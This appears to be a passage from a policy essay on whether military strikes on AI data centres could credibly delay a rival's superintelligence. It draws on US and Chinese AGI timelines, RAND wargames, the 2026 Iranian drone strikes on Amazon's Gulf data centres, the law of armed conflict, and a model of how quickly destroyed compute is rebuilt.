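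This choice of words could cause trouble after a strike. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, China agreed to use the new term too. If Washington bombed a data centre and said its only aim was to delay China's super intelligence, the statement would literally mean that it wanted to delay all Chinese AI.

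American analysts are more willing to discuss dates. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders to prepare for events that could force them to make decisions this decade, if not during this presidential term. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in "the next decade or less". These are researchers' opinions, and they allow for a wide range of dates. A government that expected AGI in two years and one that expected it in nine could both agree with Zweibelson, yet they would value a two-year delay very differently.

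If China struck American data centres, officials in Washington would probably find it easy to believe that the motive was AI. They have said publicly that they are racing for dominance, and they would assume that China was too.

### What Beijing expects

China's leaders are harder to read, partly because of a translation problem. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, as a central guide to Chinese policy through 2030. In one passage on technical innovation, the planners encourage work on AI agents and embodied intelligence (roughly, AI with a physical body), and then the exploration of a development path for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a model that does many jobs.

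Commenters on an online forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, disagreed about how significant the plan's mention of AGI is. One pointed out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another noted that it has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and preferred the translation "general-purpose". Forum comments are not authoritative on Chinese policy, but readers can check these points against the text, and they make the plan weak evidence that Beijing expects AGI soon.

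Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. One sign is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Johnson thinks success would close the gap with American companies and tie AGI models to the Party's system of governance. A government could want both without expecting to achieve them soon.

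ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The believer cites AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, where local governments are pooling computing power and data. The sceptic replies that the details of these initiatives mostly concern healthcare, city management and self-driving cars, and that the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse. Some of the projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips by 2025, a tiny fraction of the number at New Carlisle. This information is now old, and local officials may use a fashionable term like AGI simply to attract money.

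Chinese companies are clearer about their goals. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies and institutes are aiming for AGI. It also says that the national government shares this goal, but the wording of the Five-Year Plan alone can't support that claim. The Wire China argues that foreign analysts have misread Beijing's emphasis on using AI for economic growth as a lack of interest in the frontier, and points to two strong recent models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. But good models are better evidence of what the laboratories can do than of when the Politburo expects AGI.

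Some Chinese scientists doubt that large language models can lead to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* collects their objections and recommends that Americans take China's alternative projects seriously. In 2021, for example, scientists in Beijing proposed supplementing large models with agents that learn by interacting with natural environments. An adviser who shared these doubts would think that destroying a cluster that trains language models does little to delay AGI, and would conclude that the attacker wanted something else.

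Most likely, several Chinese laboratories want AGI, officials want powerful general-purpose AI and technological leadership, and China's leaders have no firm public date in mind, though their private views could be quite different. If so, they would be closer to the year-15 target than to the year-3 one. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years, and it tightened the restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese leaders could therefore see a strike on data centres as another way of pursuing the same policy.

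### What RAND's exercises found

RAND has tested how Americans might react to news about AGI dates in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Players, who include policymakers, researchers and people from industry, spend two hours acting as the president's senior advisers in a crisis. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 sessions in about a year across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at roughly 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

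*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of delay. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold it said amounted to AGI. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the players recommended a course of action to the president.

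The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they each meant by AGI. Players who thought that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that was fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up their own. Those who worried most about safety would give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

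The players also had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable. A 12-month goal can be a real forecast, a slogan or a way to get a budget approved, so American officials might strike over a deadline that Chinese engineers privately thought absurd.

These results give limited support to the first half of the argument, that people who think time is short will accept more risk to gain more of it. The players brought their own opinions, so those who were already hawkish about China may simply have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. They also all advised the American president, so none of them had to decide, as a Chinese leader, what an American attack meant.

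Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, has much the same format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee and again had to recommend an American response.

### Who plays China

Some games do include a Chinese team. In Intelligence Rising, which is probably the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. This illustrates how a delaying measure can lead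 to a crisis over something else, but the moderator decided that outcome, so it is evidence of what the game's designers expect of Beijing.

In *Red Kraken*, a wargame by the think tank CSIS, a bipartisan group of Americans played Washington during a Taiwan crisis in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. The agent may well represent Chinese cyber tactics better than American players would. But it can hardly show how Chinese leaders would interpret a strike meant to delay AGI, because no past operation resembles one.

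An older simulation with real Chinese participants suggests how much these substitutes could miss. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door exercise from the 2010s about a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The move deeply alarmed the Chinese participants, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and harder to hit.

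That was one session, and it had nothing to do with AI. But if Americans had played both sides, moving the carrier might well have reassured the Chinese team, and the organisers would have concluded that it worked. Exercises on AGI have the same weakness, and it is probably worse there, because both sides knew what an aircraft carrier was for, whereas even the American players in Two Moonshots couldn't agree on what AGI meant.

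### Would sharing evidence about dates help?

Suppose the United States strikes and then shows Chinese officials its evidence that AGI is three years away. If they find it convincing, they have less reason to think the Americans were attacking their economy, but they also learn that the delay may keep them from reaching AGI first. In the earlier calculation, a target that changed its mind in this way would raise its estimate of the damage from 16 percentage points to 68. The evidence could easily replace the fear of economic war with the fear of domination.

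Evidence that AGI is a long way off would be more reassuring, particularly before a strike, when it might persuade the attacker not to strike at all. But a government about to build AGI would also want its rivals to think that AGI was decades away, so they would have little reason to trust its word alone.

Shared tests might help more. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. If both used similar tests, they could agree on what current models can do even if they disagreed about what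 comes next. They would still know little about the models that companies keep for internal use, which matter most to a nervous rival.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement so far has no means of enforcement or verification and compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduced secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The White House hasn't explained what would count as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". An attacker could use the channel to explain a strike within minutes, but the target would have reason to doubt an explanation from the government that had just bombed it.

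The two presidents also discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen in November but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance. They would need one to usefully compare expected dates. In Two Moonshots, players with different ideas of AGI disagreed about how much time was left despite having all read the same intelligence.

Governments that want their reasons for a strike to be believed would do better to explain their expectations about AGI in peacetime. If American officials had told their Chinese counterparts for years when they expected AGI and why, a claim to have acted on that belief would look less like an excuse invented after the bombing. A Chinese government that had shown little interest in AGI might decide to hurry after hearing this. But the American government already announces on a public website that it is racing for dominance in superintelligence, so Beijing probably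 knows about that goal, though it has heard much less about when Washington expects to reach it.

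## Can a strike on training hardware spare the economy and the armed forces?

An attacker could make limited aims easier to believe by destroying only the computers that train frontier models. If banks, hospitals and the armed forces kept working, the target would have less reason to suspect economic warfare or the start of a larger attack. But training often shares its chips, buildings and power supply with other work, and outsiders can rarely tell where each kind of work is done.

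### The many uses of one chip

Training a model and running a finished one, which is called inference, both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can usually do either. Inference might be used to help a student with an essay, check a bank's transactions for fraud or sort drone footage for an army. Large training runs differ mainly in needing very fast connections between the chips.

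The leading AI companies spend heavily on both training and inference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D had taken the larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D (about $4.1 billion) and 40% on inference ($2.7 billion). In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

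AI companies spend only a small part of their R&D compute budgets on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put these final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's share was still about 10% in 2025, final runs used only about 5% of all its compute. To cause a long delay, an attacker would also have to stop the experiments, many of which are small enough to run almost anywhere.

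The same building often does several of these jobs. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic. Anyone who bombed Colossus 2 to stop Grok 5 would also have hit Anthropic's work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has software that distributes its computing among different chips and cloud providers.

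The armed forces rent from some of the same companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud contract with the Pentagon. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves data centres in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. But Google allows even top secret work in data centres that it manages. The United States also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up its air strikes on Iran. Anthropic had built Claude partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon site in Indiana, presumably the one at New Carlisle. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, experts warn that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in a war. American generals could therefore see a strike on a training site as an attack on their ability to fight.

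An attacker would struggle to find out what it was about to hit. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where each customer's work runs, and that work can move between regions with little interruption. Even a data centre's owner may not know what it is being used for. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they couldn't tell how the Israeli military was using the company's services.

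### What else stops

A hypothetical site has 100 units of computing capacity. Frontier training uses 40, smaller experiments use 20, the owner's chatbot and business customers use 30, and tenants including a hospital group and the defence ministry use the last 10. Destroying the site to stop frontier training would also remove the other 60 units, which is one and a half times the capacity the attacker meant to destroy.

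The final losses depend on how the target responds. Suppose the owner has a second, identical site and can move work freely between the two. It could pause frontier training there and use the 40 units to restore service to every customer and tenant. The public would notice a few days of disruption, but training would have stopped at both sites, twice the loss that the attacker caused directly. Or the government, afraid of falling behind, could order the owner to keep all its training going. The owner would then have to cut off the second site's customers to make room, and 80 units of service would be lost instead of 40.

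An attacker can choose which building to hit, but the target decides which work to give up. If the target protects its economy, the lasting damage falls mostly on AI development, as the attacker intended. If the target protects its AI programme, the public will see the strike as an attack on hospitals and businesses, and the government may be happy to let people believe that.

Real companies have less freedom than this. Large training runs need fast connections that the second site may lack, and customers may lose data they never copied elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the capacity its cloud partners use to serve its models, and so could be unable to use it for research.

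### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iran's attacks on data centres in March 2026 are a practical example, although Iran was retaliating in the war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February, not trying to slow AI progress. On 1 March its Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

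According to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, the services that failed included the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software company Snowflake. Some banks also had outages. Amazon has more than 900 data centres worldwide and urged its customers to move their work out of the region. Even so, its public record of the incident, copied by Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), stayed open for almost 50 days, perhaps partly because the attacks continued. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and SMEX mentions further damage there in April.

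Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked to "identify" how the centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Intercept describes the aim as to "highlight" that support. The word "identify" suggests that Iran did not yet know what the support was. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used these buildings. Nearly eight weeks later, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), still found no public information to settle whether the sites had contributed to military operations.

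There is reason to doubt that armed forces used the Gulf sites, at least for secret American data. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March. If any armed forces did use the sites, it was more likely to run AI close to the fighting, since shorter distances allow faster responses. This is only an inference from how militaries generally work.

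Analysts proposed several motives. Those at RUSI thought Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, to weaken or learn about enemy military systems, to disrupt daily life so that ordinary people felt the war, or all of these at once. Two scholars at the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, thought Iran was punishing American companies and threatening to do more. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing how much harm a direct conflict with it would cause. None of them suggested that Iran wanted to delay anyone's AI research.

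The actions of the governments involved show that they treated data centres as part of the war, though they seem to have said little about Iran's motives. On 5 March American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran, which *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes as a response. Six days later a strike on a data centre linked to Bank Sepah interrupted salary payments to Iranian soldiers and knocked out the bank's online services, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The same day, an Iranian news outlet listed as legitimate targets 29 more sites belonging to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. CSIS's Emily Harding wanted Washington to declare that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and to meet the first test of that policy with decisive force.

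According to a Euronews report that SMEX quotes, Iran had picked most of the listed sites because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services. Someone who saw only the list could have taken it for a campaign against American AI. A strike that really was meant to delay AI could just as easily be mistaken for an attack with some other aim. If China bombed a shared American site to slow a training run, analysts would probably offer much the same explanations as they did for Iran, and bank customers who couldn't reach their money would find most of those explanations more plausible than a worry about AGI.

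### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian ones, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. According to Just Security, a data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring the attacker a definite military advantage at that time. Storing intelligence or running a targeting system would count as a contribution, but holding personnel records for park rangers would not. Future military use can also count, but only if it is almost certain. When in doubt, the attacker must presume the building is civilian, so Iran, for example, could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what was inside.

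Many data centres are dual-use, serving both civilians and the military. Lawyers generally agree that military use can make the whole building a military objective. The attack must still be proportionate, so the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a building holds ten servers used by the army and 90 used by civilians, the United States and Israel hold that the attacker may treat it as one target and need not count the loss of the 90. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them, and must use a more precise method if it can, such as a cyberattack on the ten.

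On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as patients who die because a hospital loses its systems. Inconvenience doesn't count, so a few days without banking would not make an attack unlawful unless it led to something like severe hunger. But an attacker can hardly foresee such harm if it doesn't know who the customers are.

Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes and that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. A Just Security analysis finds the public evidence too thin for a definite judgement, but agrees that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use. That caution seems right about Iran, since the missing facts could change the answer. Political leaders are less careful. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* criticises an American ambassador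 for saying that infrastructure with "commingled" military use is "absolutely a legitimate target", a claim Iran could use almost word for word to defend its own strikes.

A strike meant to delay AI progress is hard to justify under these rules. A training run that might lead to superintelligence in two years contributes nothing to military action today, and preventing a danger that may never arise is a speculative advantage, not a definite one. Having trained a military model in the past doesn't make a site a lawful target either. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a specialist in international law, told The Intercept that a site could become a target while it was training a model for use in current operations, for example to improve the model's ability to classify objects. An attacker looking for legal cover would therefore want to show that the site supported the target country's armed forces, but a stronger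 case for this would make the strike look more like an ordinary act of war and less like an attempt to gain time.

(All this concerns how states may fight once a conflict exists. A state that bombed a data centre in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all, and self-defence against a future technology would be a hard case to make.)

### Three ways to separate training from everything else

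Most proposals for separation aim to keep military work away from civilians. Moffet and Travers argue that states have a duty to house military and civilian work in different buildings, and SMEX wants a strict firewall. UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires physical separation. South Korea already has a central data centre for its armed forces. According to Just Security, North Korea's attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. But Israel says commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that government data centres can't match.

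A company training a commercial model would fall on the civilian side of this division, where attacks are illegal. To help an attacker that wants only delay, states would have to separate frontier training from both military work and ordinary civilian services.

Remote siting, which MAIM's proponents recommend, is technically the easiest step. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference works better close to its users, but a training run can take place almost anywhere. Companies are already partly doing this for other reasons. According to the Modern War Institute, 67% of planned new American data centres are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Some also have their own power plants, so an attacker could cut their electricity without blacking out a city. But distance protects only a site's neighbours, because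 a remote site can still serve banks and hospitals hundreds of miles away.

Dedicated research clusters would deal with that by keeping customers out. This would be expensive, because a company could no longer shift chips between research and customers as demand changed. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that a cluster served no customers, because research involves plenty of inference too. Researchers run finished models all the time to test them and to produce training data.

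Separation would also shorten the delay. If a company with OpenAI's even split lost all its research chips, it could move half of its remaining chips to research and continue at half its former pace, if it was willing to halve its service to customers. The attacker might then feel it had to hit the customer-serving sites as well, which separation was supposed to prevent.

The most modest idea is for each state to declare certain data centres civilian, keep frontier training and military work out of them, and promise not to attack the other side's. The list might cover the sites that hospitals, banks and water companies depend on. Just Security similarly suggests that armed forces could at least keep military data away from health and banking systems. An attacker that spared every declared site would give the target evidence it could check within hours. But both sides would need inspections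 like those in MIRI's treaty, or a government could hide a training run in a data centre it had declared as a hospital's.

### Would a separate site make the attack easier to interpret?

A strike that hit only training hardware would probably help the target rule out some explanations, but not dominance, the one it would fear most. Suppose that before a strike, the target sees a 40% chance that its rival's aim is delay, a 30% chance that it is general economic or military damage, and a 30% chance that it is dominance. A strike on a mixed site serves all three aims about equally well, so it would barely change these estimates.

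Now let the rival hit a dedicated training site and leave everything else alone. The target thinks that a rival seeking delay or dominance would do this with probability 0.9, but that one wanting general damage would do it with probability only 0.2. The new estimates are

| Aim | Before | After a strike on a dedicated site |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 40% | 52% |
| General damage | 30% | 9% |
| Dominance | 30% | 39% |

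Delay is now the most likely explanation by a wider margin, but dominance has also become more likely. The odds between them are still four to three in favor of delay, so the target can infer from the separation that the attack was about AI, but not whether the attacker means to stop.

The numbers are invented, but separation also has a benefit that doesn't depend on them. If hospitals stayed open and the army's systems kept running, leaders would face less public pressure to retaliate at once, and generals would have less reason to fear an imminent invasion. That would give the attacker time to explain itself and the target time to check that explanation.

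### Would it make an attack more likely?

A strike on an isolated site is more tempting because it does less harm. A government that would never bomb a building that holds hospital records might bomb a warehouse of research chips in the desert. Moffet and Travers worry that armed forces which share commercial clouds could be using civilians as a "digital shield". Mixing frontier training with civilian services may protect that training in much the same way, even if no one intends it.

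León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that putting military work on systems shared with civilians could also make a strike more likely, since it gives the enemy a reason to attack a building it would otherwise have to leave alone. Moving military work out of a civilian data centre therefore probably makes that building safer, but moving civilian work away from a training site probably makes the site less safe.

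Whether the second change is worth making depends on how much more often states would strike. If a strike on a mixed site led to war half the time, and a strike on an isolated one a fifth of the time, separation would reduce the overall risk of war as long as it made strikes less than two and a half times as likely. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers. MAIM's proponents could argue that isolated sites make the threat of sabotage more credible, so states would need to carry it out less often. But if sites are easier to attack, a nervous government may also strike projects that MAIM was never meant to cover.

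Location complicates the choice further. The United States agreed in 2025 to help build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A rival might think it safer to strike an American cluster there than one in Indiana, but that would mean attacking a third country, and UNIDIR warns that strikes on data centres in neutral states could widen a war. The Intercept compares the siting of American data centres to the Cold War "nuclear sponge", the missile silos in thinly populated states that were meant to draw Soviet warheads away from cities. People who live near an isolated training site may object to its being used in the same way.

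A state that separates its training sites while its rival doesn't would make its own programme the easier one to attack. Governments that fear losing the race will therefore probably want to separate their sites only if their rivals do the same. A state can protect hospitals and water systems without an agreement with its rival, because moving them away from likely targets doesn't make its AI programme any easier to attack.

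## Does rebuilding force repeated strikes?

A state that loses its training clusters will probably try to replace them. If it can do so quickly, the attacker has to accept a short delay or strike again. A second strike makes it harder to believe that the attacker only wanted to slow AI progress.

### A model of attack and recovery

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong by July 2026, estimates how long physical attacks on AI hardware would delay superintelligence in either country. Delaney, who estimated MAIM's chances of working, mentored the project.

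The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The author assumes that superintelligence would need a certain level of effective compute and calculates when each country would reach it without an attack.

The author takes the growth in the world's supply of AI chips from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the division of those chips among countries and sites from Epoch AI's data. The author puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of an attack as the United States closes some of the ways China gets foreign chips. The speed of algorithmic progress comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, in which extra compute also improves the algorithms because it allows more experiments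 and more AI researchers.

An attack removes some of the chips, and the model recalculates the date. The author varies the share destroyed, whether the attacker also disrupts chip production, whether the attacks continue, and whether the target's government hands the surviving chips to its leading AI company.

In the minimal scenario, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI compute hardly changes the date of superintelligence, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the last year's did. The maximum delay from disrupting chip production is nearly ten times as long. But this disruption works best early and loses most of its effect once powerful models exist, because by then the target has installed most of the chips it needs.

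The medium scenario combines both kinds of attack. The longest delay is not much greater, but the attack remains effective until later, because a target that has lost its old chips depends more on new ones.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker also keeps destroying 90% of the new compute that the target brings online each month. This works much better than anything else, but no scenario delays superintelligence by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year of development. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, and a delay of several years would require hitting dozens of targets.

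### Why a 90% loss can mean a short delay

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how new construction makes up for the damage. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. A year later the country has 110 units instead of the 200 it would have had, which puts it about ten months behind. After three years it has 710 units instead of 800 and is only about two months behind.

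The table compares this with an attack that stops 90% of new chips but spares the old ones, and with a campaign that destroys 90% of both. Each figure is the number of months the country's compute is behind schedule.

| Time since the attack | 90% of old chips destroyed | 90% of new chips stopped | 90% of old and new chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 years | 4 | 19 | 40 |
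| 3 years | 2 | 27 | 40 |

While the campaign lasts, the target has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. But a tenth of a total that doubles every year also doubles every year, so the target reaches each level 40 months late and the campaign never stops it altogether. The author of the strike model reaches the same conclusion by a more complicated route and calls the result "delay, not denial". (The simple version ignores algorithms. Further improvements would shorten the delay, while the experiments that the target could no longer run would lengthen it.)

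The target can also make better use of the chips it still has. In the strike model, the government can take 90% of the country's surviving and future compute and give it to the leading company for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After some of the minimal attacks on chip supply, the leading company has more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. The author calls such attacks "involuntary industrial policy".

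Suppose the leading company has 20 of its country's 100 units and uses 37% of them, the model's starting figure, to serve customers. That leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack then destroys 80 of the country's units, and the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 20. The company now has 18 units for research, so AI research would speed up, while everyone else in the country, including banks and hospitals, would have to manage with 2.

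Governments may well concentrate their chips in this way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. If China concentrated its chips before an attack, it would have less to gain from doing so afterwards.

### What the short delays depend on

The most important assumption is that the target keeps racing. The author expects an attack to scare off private investors and insurers, so the results hold only if the government pays whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. If the attack in the simple example also halved new construction, the country would have 360 units after three years and would be 14 months behind instead of two.

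Investors would have good reason to hesitate. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), how quickly a data centre starts running affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do, and a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million during its lifetime. A company that expected another attack might prefer to build abroad.

Waiting for electricity could slow rebuilding even for a government with unlimited money. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, says a large data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build, but waits for a grid connection are stretching the total to four to six years in major markets. That is probably too pessimistic for a government that treats rebuilding as an emergency and can move its own projects to the front of the queue. The largest AI sites already take less than two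 years, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Whether the target keeps racing also depends on how it interprets the strike. A government that suspects a bid for dominance will spend heavily to recover, but one that believes the attacker only wanted time, and receives a reasonable offer of talks, might choose to slow down. The model's short delays therefore apply when the attacker has failed to reassure its target, and a believable assurance could gain more time than a second round of bombing.

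The results also depend on AI speeding up its own development. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that superintelligence requires, so no attack on hardware can hold a determined state back permanently. If the returns to AI research are low, chips will matter for longer and an attack will gain more time, but the attacker would also have less reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centres to become unnecessary eventually, as algorithms and hardware improve and developers learn to train models across scattered sites, after which strikes on data centres would achieve little.

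### Why a strike that looks limited gains little time

An attacker that wants its aims to look limited could strike only a few sites, but these results suggest that the target could soon make up the loss. To gain years, the attacker would have to hit dozens of sites or keep attacking, and either would look like the start of a war. The author notes that China would be much more likely to strike if destroying a handful of data centres were enough, because it could then present the strike as limited and offer negotiations.

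Attacks on chip production gain the most time when they come early, but that is when there is the least evidence that superintelligence is close, so the target is least likely to believe the attack was about AI. The author considers it plausible that China might blockade Taiwan, where American companies get most of their AI chips, to slow American AI, but few people in Washington would believe that was the reason.

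The author also argues that time gained by bombing is worth less than time gained in other ways. A state may want the delay because it fears what a rival would do with superintelligence, but by attacking, it shows the rival that it is a threat and gives up any chance of generous treatment if the rival wins anyway. A state may instead want time for safety research, but after an attack the target would probably move its research into hardened sites under military control and work on whatever could defeat the attacker. Those are bad conditions for careful safety work.

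The author thinks an American strike on China would be enormously difficult and a Chinese strike on the United States almost infeasible. China would have more sites to hit and is less able to project force overseas. It also relies heavily on Nvidia chips, so attacking America's chip supply would damage China's too, and American retaliation would probably leave China further behind. If that is right, the United States is more able to carry out a delaying strike, but it already leads and would find it harder to claim self-defence.

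### What a second strike reveals

Suppose the United States destroys China's largest clusters to gain two years, but nine months later satellite pictures show that the replacements are nearly ready. The reasons for the first strike still apply, so Washington can accept the shorter delay or attack again. The second attack will probably have to be larger, because China has had time to disperse and protect its new sites, and China will rebuild after that one too.

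An attacker is most likely to stop if it wanted the delay to complete a project it can finish, such as a defence against engineered diseases. A state that only fears its rival's AI will have the same reason to attack each time the rival rebuilds.

A second strike can tell the target much more than the first did. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the first strike raised the target's estimate that its rival sought dominance from 30% to 36%. Suppose an attacker seeking dominance would strike the rebuilt sites with probability 0.9. One that wanted only delay would do so with probability 0.3, because it has often finished what it needed the time for. After a second strike, the estimate becomes

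(0.36 × 0.9) / (0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3) ≈ 63%.

That is seven times the 9% cut-off for escalating and well above the 40% cut-off for a target with dispersed data centres and a secure means of retaliation. A resilient government that chose not to retaliate after the first strike might therefore do so after the second.

If the target rebuilt in plain view and the attacker left it alone, the estimate would fall to between 7% and 8%, just under the lower cut-off. No speech about limited aims is likely to lower it that far. But the target gets this evidence only after it has rebuilt, and it may have retaliated long before then.

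The strike model complicates this inference. If one attack delays AI progress by only a few months, a state that sincerely wanted a two-year delay might have to attack again. If the probability that such a state strikes again is 0.8 rather than 0.3, a second strike raises the target's estimate that the attacker seeks dominance only from 36% to 39%. A target that understood how quickly chips can be replaced would learn little about the attacker's motives from a second strike.

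A state that bombs each new cluster to gain one more year keeps its rival out of frontier AI for as long as the bombing continues. The rival would therefore have good reason to escalate even if it knew that the attacker had never wanted dominance.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide some evidence of how states respond. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor outside Baghdad where French technicians were working. Israel called the attack defensive and said Iraq planned to use the reactor to make weapons, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. The article also says the Israelis exaggerated what the reactor could produce. According to USC Dornsife, France had also promised to shut down the reactor if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons.

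In *Revisiting Osirak*, the historian Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the results of Israel's strike. The strike forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also gave Saddam Hussein a strong reason to seek a bomb and triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

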